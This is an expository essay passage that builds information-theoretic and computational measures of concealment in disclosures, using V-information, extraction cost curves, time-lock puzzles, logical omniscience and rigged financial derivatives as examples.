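Buyers care less about bits than about what they can do with an answer. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, generalise V-information by replacing log loss with any payoff. Let u(y,c) be the payoff to a receiver who responds with c when the truth is y. The response can be a guess, a purchase or anything else. The best average payoff that a class V can reach with the disclosure is

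Uᵘ_V(Y|X) = sup over d in V of E[u(Y, d[X])]

where d is a decision procedure and "sup" is the highest value that V can attain or approach. The generalised information is the gain from having the disclosure:

Iᵘ_V(X→Y) = Uᵘ_V(Y|X) − Uᵘ_V(Y|∅)

If receivers respond with probabilities and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, this measure is ordinary V-information. If the payoff is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the gain in accuracy. The long contract raises lay readers' accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 and experts' from 0.5 to 1, so the gains are 0.4 and 0.5, and the gap is only 0.1.

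The gap between expert and lay readers can be much larger in money than in bits. Suppose a buyer gains $10 from a safe product, loses $1,000 from an unsafe one, and gets nothing if she walks away. With no information, she walks away. An expert reads the contract and buys only safe products, which is worth $5 on average. A lay reader who concludes "safe" still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If she bought, she would lose $91 on average (0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $1,000), so she walks away whatever she concludes. For this decision, the contract is worth no more to her than the ciphertext, even though it gives her more than half a bit of information.

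Anwar and colleagues also divide the gap by the information that the better-placed class receives, which gives the share of the value that the other class cannot reach. For the same contract and readers, that share is 47% when measured in bits, 20% in accuracy and 100% in dollars. A standard of honest disclosure based on a gap would therefore have to specify the payoff, and the sensible choice is the payoff from the decision the receiver faces.

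### Single cases

V-information is an average, and a buyer usually has one contract. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a version for a single case (x,y), called pointwise V-information:

PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the procedure in V that predicts best without documents, and g′ is the one that predicts best with them. V-information is the average of PVI over all cases.

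PVI can be negative in a single case. If a lay reader initially gives the truth a probability of 50%, decoding the contract correctly raises it to 90%, for a PVI of 0.848 bits, while decoding it wrongly lowers it to 10%, for a PVI of −2.32 bits. For a buyer with the ciphertext, PVI stays near zero. PVI can therefore distinguish a reader who learned nothing from one who ended up worse informed, a difference that is lost in an average. This is close to the distinction between concealment and deception, but PVI does not measure the sender's intention.

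In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether sentences were grammatical. For "Wash you!", which the dataset labels ungrammatical, the PVI was −4.6 bits. Reading the sentence cut the probability BERT gave that label to about a twenty-fifth of what it would have been otherwise, even though nobody had set out to mislead the model. The researchers also judged that some other sentences with very low scores were mislabelled.

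PVI still depends on a population of cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" could be a restaurant review or a film review, and would have a different PVI in each collection. To get a figure for the unsafe contracts, one has to fit g and g′ to the full mixture of contracts and then average the PVI over the unsafe ones. Computing V-information on the unsafe contracts alone would give zero, because every answer would be "unsafe" and a procedure that always printed that word would have no loss for a document to reduce.

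Without such a breakdown, an average can hide the few disclosures that buyers cannot decode. Suppose a seller picks one contract in every hundred at random, encrypts it, and writes the rest in plain words. The contracts give ordinary buyers 0.99 bits on average, 0.01 less than they give the key holder. Zhang and colleagues use 0.01 as the tolerance in their tests, because an estimate can land slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero. The gap would not exceed that tolerance, even though one buyer in a hundred has learned nothing.

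A gap measured in bits can also understate rare dangers. If only one product in a hundred is unsafe, the entropy of Y is 0.081 bits, so a seller could hide every unsafe product and the gap would be at most that large. A payoff measure with a large penalty for buying an unsafe product would reflect the harm.

### Estimating it from a sample

Researchers estimate V-information from a sample because nobody can average over every contract a seller might write. They usually train one model with the documents and another without them, then compare the models' losses on cases neither has seen.

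Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error from using a finite sample. Let D be a sample of N cases, and let Î_V(X→Y; D) be the V-information calculated on that sample alone. If every log-probability that the class can return lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

|I_V(X→Y) − Î_V(X→Y; D)| ≤ 4ℜ_N(G_V) + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

The term ℜ_N(G_V) is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its procedures can fit pure noise. A rich class fits noise well and so needs more data, while a very simple one may miss the real connection between X and Y. The second term accounts for chance variation in which examples are sampled. If the class never gives any answer a probability below 1/16, B is 4 bits. With δ = 0.01, the second term is then about 0.24 bits for 10,000 contracts and about 0.024 bits for a million. The first term typically also shrinks in proportion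 to 1/√N.

This is an advantage over mutual information, which is hard to estimate for complex data such as text. But 10,000 contracts is a lot, and a gap combines two estimates, each with its own error.

The bound also assumes that researchers find the best procedure in the class. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), who use V-information in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* to compare what people and machines can learn from product listings, acknowledge that training a large language model does not guarantee this. If training does not produce the best document reader, the estimate will usually be too low. Poor training could therefore create a false gap between lay readers and experts if it affects the model standing in for lay readers, or hide a real gap if it affects the model standing in for experts.

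### Gaps that nobody intended

Even an exactly measured gap may have an innocent cause. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a message in French, which has no value to a class that understands only English. A French seller who writes "Ce produit est dangereux" has chosen the plainest words she can, but the gap between French and English readers is still a full bit. Frey and Ethayarajh likewise define their central concept by its outcome, as a change in presentation that sways AI agents without making things materially worse for people. A change qualifies whether a seller planned it, copied it from a competitor or made it by accident.

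Prior knowledge has the same effect. An engineer who already knows which alloy the supplier uses can skip part of the long contract. Prior knowledge can even reverse the gap. An insider who already knows that the product is unsafe gains nothing from the plain sentence, while a stranger gains 1 bit. The insider's gain minus the stranger's is then −1 bit, although the insider is at least as well informed throughout. Giving both classes the same background avoids this, as does comparing how much each class still doesn't know after reading, H_V(Y|X).

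The gap can also be negative when one class contains the other. Suppose four products in five are safe, and the seller labels each one plainly. One class of readers can only predict "certainly safe", "certainly unsafe" or "fifty-fifty". Without the label, their best prediction is "fifty-fifty", which has a loss of 1 bit. With the label, their loss is zero, so it gives them 1 bit. If the class is enlarged so that readers can also predict "80% safe", their loss without the label falls to 0.722 bits. Their loss with it is still zero, so the label gives them only 0.722 bits. The larger class predicts at least as well both with and without the label, but its V-information is lower.

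The blunt readers' 1 bit is more than the 0.722 bits that Shannon's measure finds in the label. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) defines a quantity that accounts for the excess. Its V-entropy gap, G_V, is the amount by which a class's entropy exceeds Shannon's. Substituting it into the definition of V-information gives

I_V(X→Y) = I(X;Y) + G_V(Y) − G_V(Y|X)

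For the blunt readers, G_V(Y) is 0.278 bits, a penalty that comes entirely from stating the base rate badly. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore claim that a larger class finds a task at least as easy as a smaller class does only if both can model how common each answer is. A fair comparison between lay readers and experts needs the same condition.

Everything so far also depends on the choice of Y. The long contract may give lay readers a full bit about whether delivery is free and almost nothing about whether the product is safe. If Y is a list of 100 independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false, a seller can make one of them undecodable and still leave buyers with 99 bits out of 100. Wang and Dai (2026) similarly argue in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* that what a message in a communication system has to preserve depends on the prediction target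 and on what the receiver already knows. Someone other than the sender should probably choose Y, since a sender with something to hide would choose the delivery terms.

### The best reader in the class and the actual reader

V-information measures what the best procedure in a class can learn from a disclosure, and a particular receiver may do much worse. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that share a predictor class and therefore both have 1 bit of V-information, although one never makes an error and the other is wrong half the time. It also warns against trying to fix this by shrinking the class to the one procedure a system uses. If that procedure states its answers with certainty and is sometimes wrong, its log loss is infinite and the subtraction that defines V-information is undefined.

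Wang and Dai separate the possible causes of a bad prediction by splitting the receiver's loss into three parts. If the seller knows Y for certain, the buyer's average loss is the sum of

- H(Y|X), the loss because the disclosure left something out,
- H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X), the loss because nobody in her class could use what it contained, and
- her actual loss minus H_V(Y|X), the loss because she did worse than her class could have done.

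A buyer who ends up at fifty-fifty has lost 1 bit, which can fall under any of the three parts. If the seller said nothing, the loss is an omission. If the seller sent a ciphertext, the loss falls under the second part, which includes concealment by cost. If the seller wrote a plain sentence and the buyer never opened the envelope, it falls under the third. Her guess is equally poor in each case, so a test that measures only buyers' final beliefs cannot show whether the seller concealed the information or the buyer failed to read it.

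The second part still treats effort crudely, because it counts any procedure in V as effortless and rules out all others. If V contains whatever a buyer can do in an hour, a contract that takes five minutes to decode and one that takes fifty-five have the same V-information. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* pairs V-information with time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks like noise within a given computational budget. That measure also requires setting the budget in advance, so neither one gives the minimum work needed to decode a disclosure.

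## Extraction cost as a quantity, and a definition built on it

V-information requires a receiver class fixed in advance, but one can turn it into a cost by letting the class grow. Let V_t contain every prediction procedure that finishes within t steps or hours, and let I(t) be the V-information that a disclosure gives this class about Y. A plot of I(t) against t is a cost curve.

The curve for the plain sentence about the product jumps to 1 bit within seconds. For the long contract, suppose the curve reaches 0.531 bits after an hour's reading, as before, and 1 bit after a week's work, which settles the question. The ciphertext's curve stays near zero for longer than anyone will live.

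The extraction cost of a share s of the fact is the smallest budget at which that share becomes usable:

C_s(X→Y) = min{t : I(t) ≥ s × I(X;Y)}

For the contract, half the fact costs at most an hour and all of it costs up to a week.

A cost curve should never fall as the budget grows, because a reader with more time can always stop early. V-information meets this requirement if every V_t includes a predictor that assigns each answer its base rate, which is also necessary for a fair comparison of lay readers and experts. Uncertainty without the document is then the same at every budget, and uncertainty with the document never increases as the budget grows.

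### What to charge the receiver for

Running time is the obvious measure of extraction cost, but it depends on whether the receiver picks her program before or after she knows the input, as Halpern and Pass (2011) point out in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*. For any input, some program has the secret key or the answer written into it and finishes almost instantly, and a receiver who already knows the input could pick that program. For a cost curve, she has to pick her program before she knows the input.

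Leonid Levin's measure charges for the length of the program as well. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives the cost of producing a string w from a string u as

Kt(w|u) = min(|e| + ⌈log₂ t⌉)

The minimum is over all programs e that turn u into w, where |e| is the program's length in bits and t is its running time. Adding one bit to the program adds as much to the total as doubling the running time.

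This exchange rate comes from blind search. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a search that runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length ℓ a share of time proportional to 2^−ℓ. A program that needs t steps will finish after about 2^ℓ × t steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of that total is ℓ + log₂ t.

Suppose the seller encrypts a report with a 40-bit key. A program that contains the key decrypts the report at once. A program that tries every key is 40 bits shorter but takes up to 2⁴⁰ times as long. Both have roughly the same Levin cost, so a program no longer gets a low cost just by containing the right key.

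Levin's cost doesn't work for a single yes-or-no fact, because a program can always contain w and print it. The cost of a one-bit answer is therefore at most a small constant, whether the seller sent a plain sentence or a ciphertext. The measure works better if w lists the answers for 1,000 products and u contains all 1,000 disclosures. A program that stores the answers then needs about 1,000 bits, and one that decodes the disclosures may have a lower cost.

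Charles Bennett's logical depth resembles extraction cost, but its formal definition, which Bennett sets out in *Complexity in the Universe*, concerns how a string came about. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes an early description that sounds much more like extraction cost, in which depth is the work needed to expose a string's "buried redundancy". Formally, for a computer that runs randomly typed programs, a string is "t deep with b bits confidence" if fewer than one in 2^b of the runs that produce it finish within t steps. A string of coin tosses is shallow because a fast program can print it verbatim, and a string of a million zeros is also shallow. The second million digits of pi may be deep, though nobody has proved it.

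Depth measures the work that went into a document, which can be very different from the work of getting a fact out of it. Under Bennett's "slow growth law", no fast process can turn a shallow string into a deep one. The seller quickly makes the ciphertext from a short sentence and some coin tosses, so it is almost certainly shallow, yet no buyer can decode it. The printout of a year-long simulation, by contrast, may be deep even if its first line states the result plainly.

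Economists often charge receivers for information itself. In models of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced, a person can learn anything but pays for each reduction in her uncertainty. Linhares and Monte (2023), in *Stealth Startups, Clauses, and Add-ons*, write the cost as

k × (H(prior) − average H(posterior))

where k is the price of removing one unit of uncertainty. A buyer who moves from even odds to certainty removes 1 bit. She would pay the same price for the plain sentence and the ciphertext, since her beliefs start and end in the same place. Nothing in the formula depends on the form in which the fact reached her.

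Linhares and Monte represent obfuscation as a higher k. In one of their examples, a startup's founder chooses k before knowing whether the technology is any good, and an investor then decides how much to learn. If the investor is already inclined to invest, the founder sets k too high for the investor to learn anything. If not, the founder may do best with an intermediate k, at which the investor learns only part of the truth and sometimes invests in a technology that isn't worth it. A seller might prefer a long contract to a cipher for the same reason. But applying the model to an actual contract requires finding its k by measuring extraction cost in some other way.

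### Choosing a cost in advance

A few bits can greatly change extraction cost without telling the receiver anything about the fact itself. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret worth $1,000,000 in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Someone who has time to try 2²⁰ combinations has about a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, which is worth about 95 cents. If she learns the first 20 digits, she is certain to succeed, so those digits are worth almost $1,000,000 to her.

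A sender can use this to set almost any extraction cost, by encrypting a fact and revealing all but a chosen number of bits of the key. Each extra unknown bit doubles the search. At a billion trials a second, the longest possible searches are:

| Unknown key bits | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 20 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | about 18 minutes |
| 60 | about 37 years |
| 80 | about 38 million years |

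Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, give a rule for choosing the length of a key. If a computer can try S keys a second and the search should take T seconds on average, the key needs about log₂(2ST) bits. For an average search of one day at a billion keys a second, the key needs about 47 bits.

They call this approach unworkable for timed release, for two reasons. Splitting the keys among a thousand computers cuts the search from 37 years to about 13 days. The search time also depends on luck, because the right key may be the first one tried or the last.

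Their alternative is a puzzle whose steps a solver apparently has to do one after another. The sender multiplies two secret primes to get n, picks a starting number a, and asks the solver to square a modulo n, then square the result, and so on, t times in all. If the primes are 7 and 11, n is 77. Starting from 2, a solver who squares ten times gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Because the sender knows the primes, they can reduce this exponent modulo (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With large primes, the sender can set trillions of squarings and still find the answer quickly. The answer then unlocks the key to the message.

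This fixes the number of steps but not how long they take. In 1999, Rivest set a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he meant to last 35 years. He explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that the puzzle would have taken about 845 years at his starting speed of 3,000 squarings a second, but he assumed that hardware would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after a little over three years of computing, which MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* describes as 15 years earlier than expected. Weeks later, a second team solved it with custom-programmed chips that did the same squarings in two months, about a twentieth of the time. A standard that counts extraction cost in hours therefore has to specify the equipment.

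### Text that only looks random

Finzi and colleagues measure what a limited reader cannot predict, which they call time-bounded entropy. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data X within T steps, and score each one by its length plus its average log loss:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Let P* be the program with the lowest score. Its average loss is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), and its length is the "epiplexity", S_T(X), which measures how much structure a reader with that budget can find.

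Their Theorem 9 makes the earlier result about pseudorandom generators exact. Let G be a generator that turns a random k-bit seed, U_k, into n bits. If no efficient test can distinguish the output from coin tosses with an advantage above ε(k), then for readers limited to polynomial time

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c

S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k)

where c is a constant. Suppose a 128-bit seed produces a million bits and ε is one in a billion. The output has 128 bits of Shannon entropy, but its time-bounded entropy is at least about 999,998 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much. The reader finds almost no structure in it either. An efficient program that predicted the output noticeably better than chance could serve as a test for telling it from coin tosses, and the generator rules such tests out. (The theorem concerns seeds that grow without limit, so the figures for one seed length are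 only an illustration.)

Levin's cost for the same million bits is far lower, because a short program can contain both the generator and the seed. Finzi and colleagues count this as a failure to capture how random the string looks. I think the two measures disagree less than that suggests. If Levin's cost is the logarithm of the number of steps in a blind search, a cost of 128 or more means at least 2¹²⁸ steps, which is more than any reader can carry out. Time-bounded entropy makes the difficulty more visible because the reader has to choose a program before anyone draws the seed.

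A seller could mask a million-bit report with such a string by flipping each bit of the report where the string has a 1. An efficient reader would see only noise, but with the 128-bit seed she could recover every word. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated market data, which may hold a lot of structure for an investor to discover, but far less for one who also has the simulator's code.

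Time-bounded entropy usually makes a single yes-or-no fact look undecodable, even when the seller states it plainly. A program that reads the seller's sentence will usually be more than 1 bit longer than one that ignores it, but reading the sentence can reduce the loss by at most 1 bit, so the program that ignores it scores better. Finzi and colleagues apply their measure to whole datasets, where the reduction in loss can outweigh the length of a long program. V-information doesn't penalize program length, so it suits small facts better, as long as the seller uses a fresh key each time.

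### A candidate definition

These parts suggest a definition of concealment by cost. A message M conceals Y at budget B if

I_V_B(M→Y) ≤ ε and I(M;Y) ≥ δ

where V_B is the class of procedures that finish within B, ε is a small tolerance and δ is a larger minimum. In words, a receiver with that budget can learn almost nothing about Y from M, while a receiver without limits could learn a good deal. The combination is new here, although the usable-information measure is Xu and colleagues' and the idea of bounding the receiver comes from cryptography.

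With a budget of one hour, ε = 0.05 bits and δ = 0.9 bits, the definition sorts the seller's options as follows:

| What the seller sends | Usable within an hour | Usable without limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | 1 bit | 1 bit | disclosed |
| Nothing, or a one-time pad without its key | 0 | 0 | withheld |
| Ciphertext | about 0 | 1 bit | concealed by cost |
| Long contract | 0.531 bits | 1 bit | partly disclosed |

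The minimum δ separates concealment by cost from silence. Semantic security is roughly the special case in which V_B contains every polynomial-time procedure and ε is negligible.

The definition doesn't specify who should choose B. It also doesn't depend on whether the sender had an easier form available, so it applies equally to the rigged bank's graph and the honest bank's. A standard of honesty would need more than this definition of concealment.

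No published definition of honesty seems to give the receiver a computational budget, though a short search could easily miss one. The closest match, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), defines honesty by what the speaker believes. In its example, a football referee who passes on a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest, because he reports what he believes, but he isn't truthful. This definition doesn't take into account the effort needed to understand the report.

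### Thresholds, averages and partial answers

Any fixed threshold gives a sender a reason to stop just short of it. A tolerance of 0.05 bits is looser than it sounds, because a buyer who guesses right 63% of the time has gained only that much. A seller could also set a time-lock puzzle to take 59 minutes when the budget is an hour.

Whether a fact counts as concealed also depends on the shape of the cost curve. Suppose a fact Y is encrypted under a 60-bit key and a buyer can try a billion keys a second. After a year she has tried about 2.7% of the keys. Either she has found the right one and knows Y, or she is still at even odds, so on average she has 0.027 bits of information about Y, and the definition counts Y as concealed. After two years the average is 0.055 bits and the definition no longer counts Y as concealed, although she will still have failed to find the key about 19 times in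 20. With a time-lock puzzle that takes as long to solve as trying every key, she would have no information about Y for nearly 37 years and then gain the full bit.

Publishing the whole curve, or at least the share of the fact that remains unusable at B, is safer. For the long contract, that share was 47% at one hour. A regulator may still need a cutoff, but with this information readers can see how close a document came to it.

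Averages cause a different problem, because the effort needed to be right on average depends on which cases come up. Halpern and Pass consider someone who earns 10 for correctly stating whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime, or 1 for declining to answer. If the number is drawn at random, she can always answer "not prime" and be right about 96% of the time, so a perfect algorithm is worth almost nothing to her. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the same algorithm is worth close to 9. Likewise, a seller whose contracts are mostly harmless could use an average to make the difficult ones seem unimportant.

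Judging a sender by the worst case would be too harsh, since almost any large collection of honest documents contains one that nobody can follow. A workable compromise would be to limit the share of cases in which readers learn almost nothing. If the limit were one in a thousand, the seller who encrypts one contract in a hundred would exceed it, even though buyers learn 0.99 bits on average.

Receivers may also extract the easy part of a fact and miss the part they need. Suppose a fee could be any of 1,024 equally likely amounts, so it carries 10 bits. The first page of a contract narrows it to a range of eight amounts, and finding the exact one takes a week. A buyer with an hour gets 7 of the 10 bits, so the fee as a whole is not concealed. But to compare two sellers whose fees fall in the same range, she needs the last 3 bits. She has none of them, so taken alone they are concealed under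 the definition.

Splitting facts more finely catches this kind of hiding, but it can go too far. Almost every long document determines some detail that nobody could work out in an hour, such as the remainder when all its figures are multiplied together and divided by 97. The definition is useful only for questions whose answers could change what the receiver does.

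## Disclosing the premises without the conclusion

The long contract states each of its four crucial clauses in plain words, with no scrambled text, and the seller leaves the buyer to combine them. Many real disclosures have this form. A company can list all its loans and never mention that next year's repayments exceed its income. Whether it has disclosed its trouble depends on whether people who know the premises also know what follows from them.

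### Knowing everything that follows

In the logicians' model that counts a buyer as knowing an encrypted fact, she also counts as knowing the danger that the contract implies. At first she considers worlds with all kinds of suppliers, alloys and temperatures possible. Each clause she reads eliminates the worlds in which it is false. In every world left after the fourth clause, the product is unsafe because it contains an alloy that turns brittle in normal use. She therefore counts as knowing that it is unsafe, even if she has never thought about the four clauses together.

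Logicians write Kφ for "the agent knows φ". The model guarantees that

(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ

In the possible-worlds model of knowledge, anyone who knows a statement, and knows that it implies another, also knows the other. She also knows every truth of logic. Anyone who has learned the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) points out that changing which worlds an agent cannot tell apart can change other properties of knowledge, but these two properties always remain.

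This suits a seller who wants to say that the buyer knew everything. But it describes only what Halpern and Pucella call "ideal knowers".

### What an agent can compute

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a more realistic account in 1994, called algorithmic knowledge. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a statement and the agent's information, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". Kφ still means that an agent knows φ implicitly, while Xφ means that she knows it explicitly, because her algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. Xφ and X(φ ⇒ ψ) can both hold without Xψ, so omniscience no longer follows.

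Let φ be "the product is unsafe", S the seller and B a buyer who has had an hour with the contract. Then

X_S φ ∧ K_B φ ∧ ¬X_B φ

describes a seller who has worked out the danger and a buyer who holds all the premises but hasn't. The last two terms are a logical counterpart of concealment by cost.

An agent's algorithm can also be wrong. Halpern and Pucella call it sound if its definite answers always match what the agent implicitly knows. The buyer who gives up at page 30 gets a "?", which is sound, but the buyer who finds no warning and concludes that the product is safe gets an unsound "Yes". If an algorithm is only usually right, a "Yes" is evidence, and how far to trust it depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. If one product in a hundred is unsafe and a lay reader interprets 90% of contracts correctly, only about 8% of the products she judges unsafe are actually unsafe.

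Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare algorithmic knowledge with three other ways to avoid logical omniscience. One lists the statements an agent knows. Another requires her to be aware of a statement before she can know it, and a third lets her consider impossible worlds, in which logical truths may be false. In their least restricted forms, all four can represent an agent who knows any finite list of statements and nothing else. Because algorithmic knowledge is this flexible, we can't use it to predict anything about a buyer until we specify her algorithm, just as we can't calculate V-information until we choose V.

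In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella specifies the algorithm through fixed rules of inference. One rule allows an eavesdropper to derive a message from its encrypted form and the right key. If he has a message encrypted with one key, that key encrypted with a second, and the second key itself, he can derive the message in a few steps. No rule allows him to break a cipher, so he can't derive the message without the second key.

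### Grading conclusions by nested assumptions

Some conclusions are harder to derive than others, and a definition of concealment needs to reflect this. The traditional view of deduction doesn't, because it holds that a conclusion never contains more information than its premises. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, object that this view conflicts with results about computation. No program can decide for every argument in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", whether the conclusion follows. Even for arguments that use only "and", "or", "not" and "if", probably no program can decide this efficiently.

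D'Agostino and Floridi grade conclusions by the use of "virtual information", assumptions a reasoner makes temporarily to see where they lead. Their most basic logic forbids such assumptions, and a program can decide what follows from given premises in that logic in time proportional to the square of the input's length. Each higher level allows one more layer of assumptions within assumptions. Deciding what follows takes longer at each higher level, but still only polynomial time.

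Suppose a contract states that the bolts come from supplier P and that a product with P's bolts is unsafe. The reader needs no assumptions to reach the conclusion, so its depth is 0. If the contract says only that the bolts come from P or Q, and separate clauses imply that the product is unsafe in each case, she has to suppose that they come from P, see what follows, and then do the same for Q, so the depth is 1. If the contract also leaves open whether the bolts are coated, and has a separate clause for each of the four combinations, she has to make one supposition inside another, so the depth is 2. With k layers, she may have to follow 2ᵏ branches.

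On this scale the original long contract is as easy as possible, because each clause leads to the next and the buyer never has to suppose anything. She still needs a week, because she must find four clauses among thousands and realise that they belong together. Depth measures only part of extraction cost, the work of reasoning from premises the reader has already picked out.

Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, limit a different kind of depth, the number of layers in statements such as "Ann knows that Bob knows that the product is unsafe". In their logic, an agent who knows her own limit and hears an announcement beyond it learns no plain facts from it. An announcement within her limit lowers the limit by the announcement's depth, so if her limit is 3 and she hears an announcement of depth 2, she has 1 left. A sender could therefore use up a receiver's limit with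 complicated truths before making an announcement she would otherwise have understood.

### Learning without new facts

*Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) gives an example of someone changing her mind without learning a new fact. Ann thinks that Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her for examples of wars between two democracies. She suggests England and the United States in 1812, he rules out colonial wars, and after some thought she concedes that perhaps Russia is not so dangerous. Ann already knew about the wars, but she remembered them by date and place, not by type of government, so she had missed the pattern.

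Aragones and colleagues model a person's knowledge as a table with a row for each observation and a column for each attribute. The person wants a simple rule that predicts one column from a few others, so she asks whether a linear regression on some set of k columns can reach a given R². They proved that this problem is NP-complete for every positive R². Anyone can quickly check a proposed set, but an efficient method for finding one would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient solution.

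With 100 columns and k = 13, there are about 7 × 10¹⁵ sets to try. At 10 million regressions a second, that takes more than 22 years. If someone names the right 13 columns, checking them takes one regression. (A thousand such computers could finish the search in about eight days, so the example would defeat an individual but not a large bank.)

The result shows that someone can know the facts and still be far from knowing what they imply. It doesn't show that most patterns are hard to find, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest tables, and people use theories to narrow their search. A helpful remark can also still be dishonest, because the person who points out a pattern chooses which one to mention, and among quadrillions of sets of columns, some will fit well by accident.

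### What a stated conclusion is worth

Halpern and Pass measure how much a receiver gains from learning something that helps her compute. Let M range over the programs she could run, let u_M be her payoff from running M, and let q be what she learns. Then

value = E_q[sup over M of E(u_M | q)] − sup over M of E(u_M)

The first term is her best average payoff if she learns q before she picks a program, and the second is her best average payoff if she doesn't. This works only if she can doubt mathematical facts. For example, she may think it possible that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13.

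This explains why the value is close to 9 in the primality example when primes and non-primes are equally likely. The receiver can see the number, so she already has every relevant fact. But she has only 2²⁰ steps, and if her own methods rarely determine whether the number is prime in that time, she will mostly pass and earn 1 instead of 10.

That figure assumes a penalty for wrong answers, which Halpern and Pass leave out of this version. Without it, she could guess and earn 5 on average, so the program would be worth at most 5. In another version, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, so guessing at even odds earns nothing on average and passing is better.

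The same calculation applies to the contract. The buyer who stood to gain $10 or lose $1,000 walked away after reading for an hour. If a seller she trusts also states the conclusion, she buys only the safe products and gains $5 on average. The statement is therefore worth $5 to her, even though the contract already entailed it, but it is worth nothing to an expert who has already decoded the contract.

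An offer to explain everything can also be worthless if using it takes too much computation. Halpern and Pass imagine an informant who knows a number between 1 and 100, and a receiver who wins 100 for guessing it. A blind guess is worth 1. If the informant answers seven yes-or-no questions, the receiver can find the number by repeatedly halving the range, so the conversation is worth 99. Suppose the informant instead sends her the product of two large primes and promises to reveal the number once she has factored it. This conversation would also be worth 99 if she could compute effortlessly, but it is worth about 0 if factoring is as hard as people believe.

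### The rigged securities

The bank's securities are a more realistic case, in which buyers have all the premises and still cannot reach the conclusion. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* models a bank that holds N classes of asset. Some classes are lemons, whose assets always default. Assets in the other classes default half the time. Buyers know only that the number of lemon classes is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2n. If the bank sold the assets directly, buyers would lower their offers to allow for n lemon classes, and a bank that had fewer would be underpaid.

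Economists had thought pooling would largely solve this problem. Peter DeMarzo showed that a bank with a single large pool can sell the safer part of the pool's payments for close to its true value. Arora and colleagues instead consider a bank that creates many products, each based on its own pool of D assets. A product pays a fixed sum unless defaults in its pool exceed D/2 by more than a few standard deviations, in which case it pays nothing.

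Suppose a pool has 100 assets and its product fails if more than 65 default. With no lemons, 50 assets default on average, and the product fails about 0.09% of the time. Ten lemons raise the average to 55 and the failure rate to about 1.3%, roughly 15 times as high. Putting one of those lemons in each of ten pools would do only about a quarter as much damage in total. A dishonest bank therefore picks some of its products as a "boobytrap" and gives each about √D extra lemons, which is ten in this example. Because the same lemon classes recur in the same products, they form a dense cluster in the public graph.

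A buyer with no computational limits cannot be fooled. She doesn't know which classes are lemons, but she can check whether any set of 2n classes is overrepresented in a group of products large enough to be a trap. An honest graph almost never contains such a cluster by chance, so she can refuse any portfolio that has one. Her loss from lemons is then o(n), which grows more slowly than n. But with 1,000 classes and 2n = 100, she would have to check more than 10¹³⁹ sets.

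Real buyers can't do this, and if the hardness assumption holds, they have no efficient alternative. A rigged portfolio can then be worth much less than V − 4n, where V is its value with no lemons, and still look like an honest one worth V − o(n). If the bank had sold its assets directly, the loss could not have exceeded 2n, so the products that were supposed to protect buyers have made them worse off.

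### How well can a bank hide a cluster?

The bank needs graphs that are easy to rig and almost always hard to check. NP-completeness guarantees only that some graphs are hard to check, so Arora and colleagues rely on their stronger assumption about planted clusters in random graphs.

Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting High Log-Densities*, found limits on what a bank could hide. Consider a random graph with a million points and about 1,000 lines at each point. In any particular group of 1,000 points, each point has on average about one line to another member of the group. Suppose someone adds lines within one such group. The algorithms that Bhaskara and colleagues designed can detect it once each member has clearly more than about 32 lines to other members. Below that density, they had only slower methods that take more than polynomial time. By these figures, a bank could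 hide a cluster up to about 30 times as dense as chance would produce. (Their results describe graphs that grow without limit, so numbers for a single size are only a rough guide.)

A careless bank could be easier to catch, because points in the cluster would have more lines than average. A bank can avoid this by removing lines between the cluster and the rest of the graph until each point's total looks normal.

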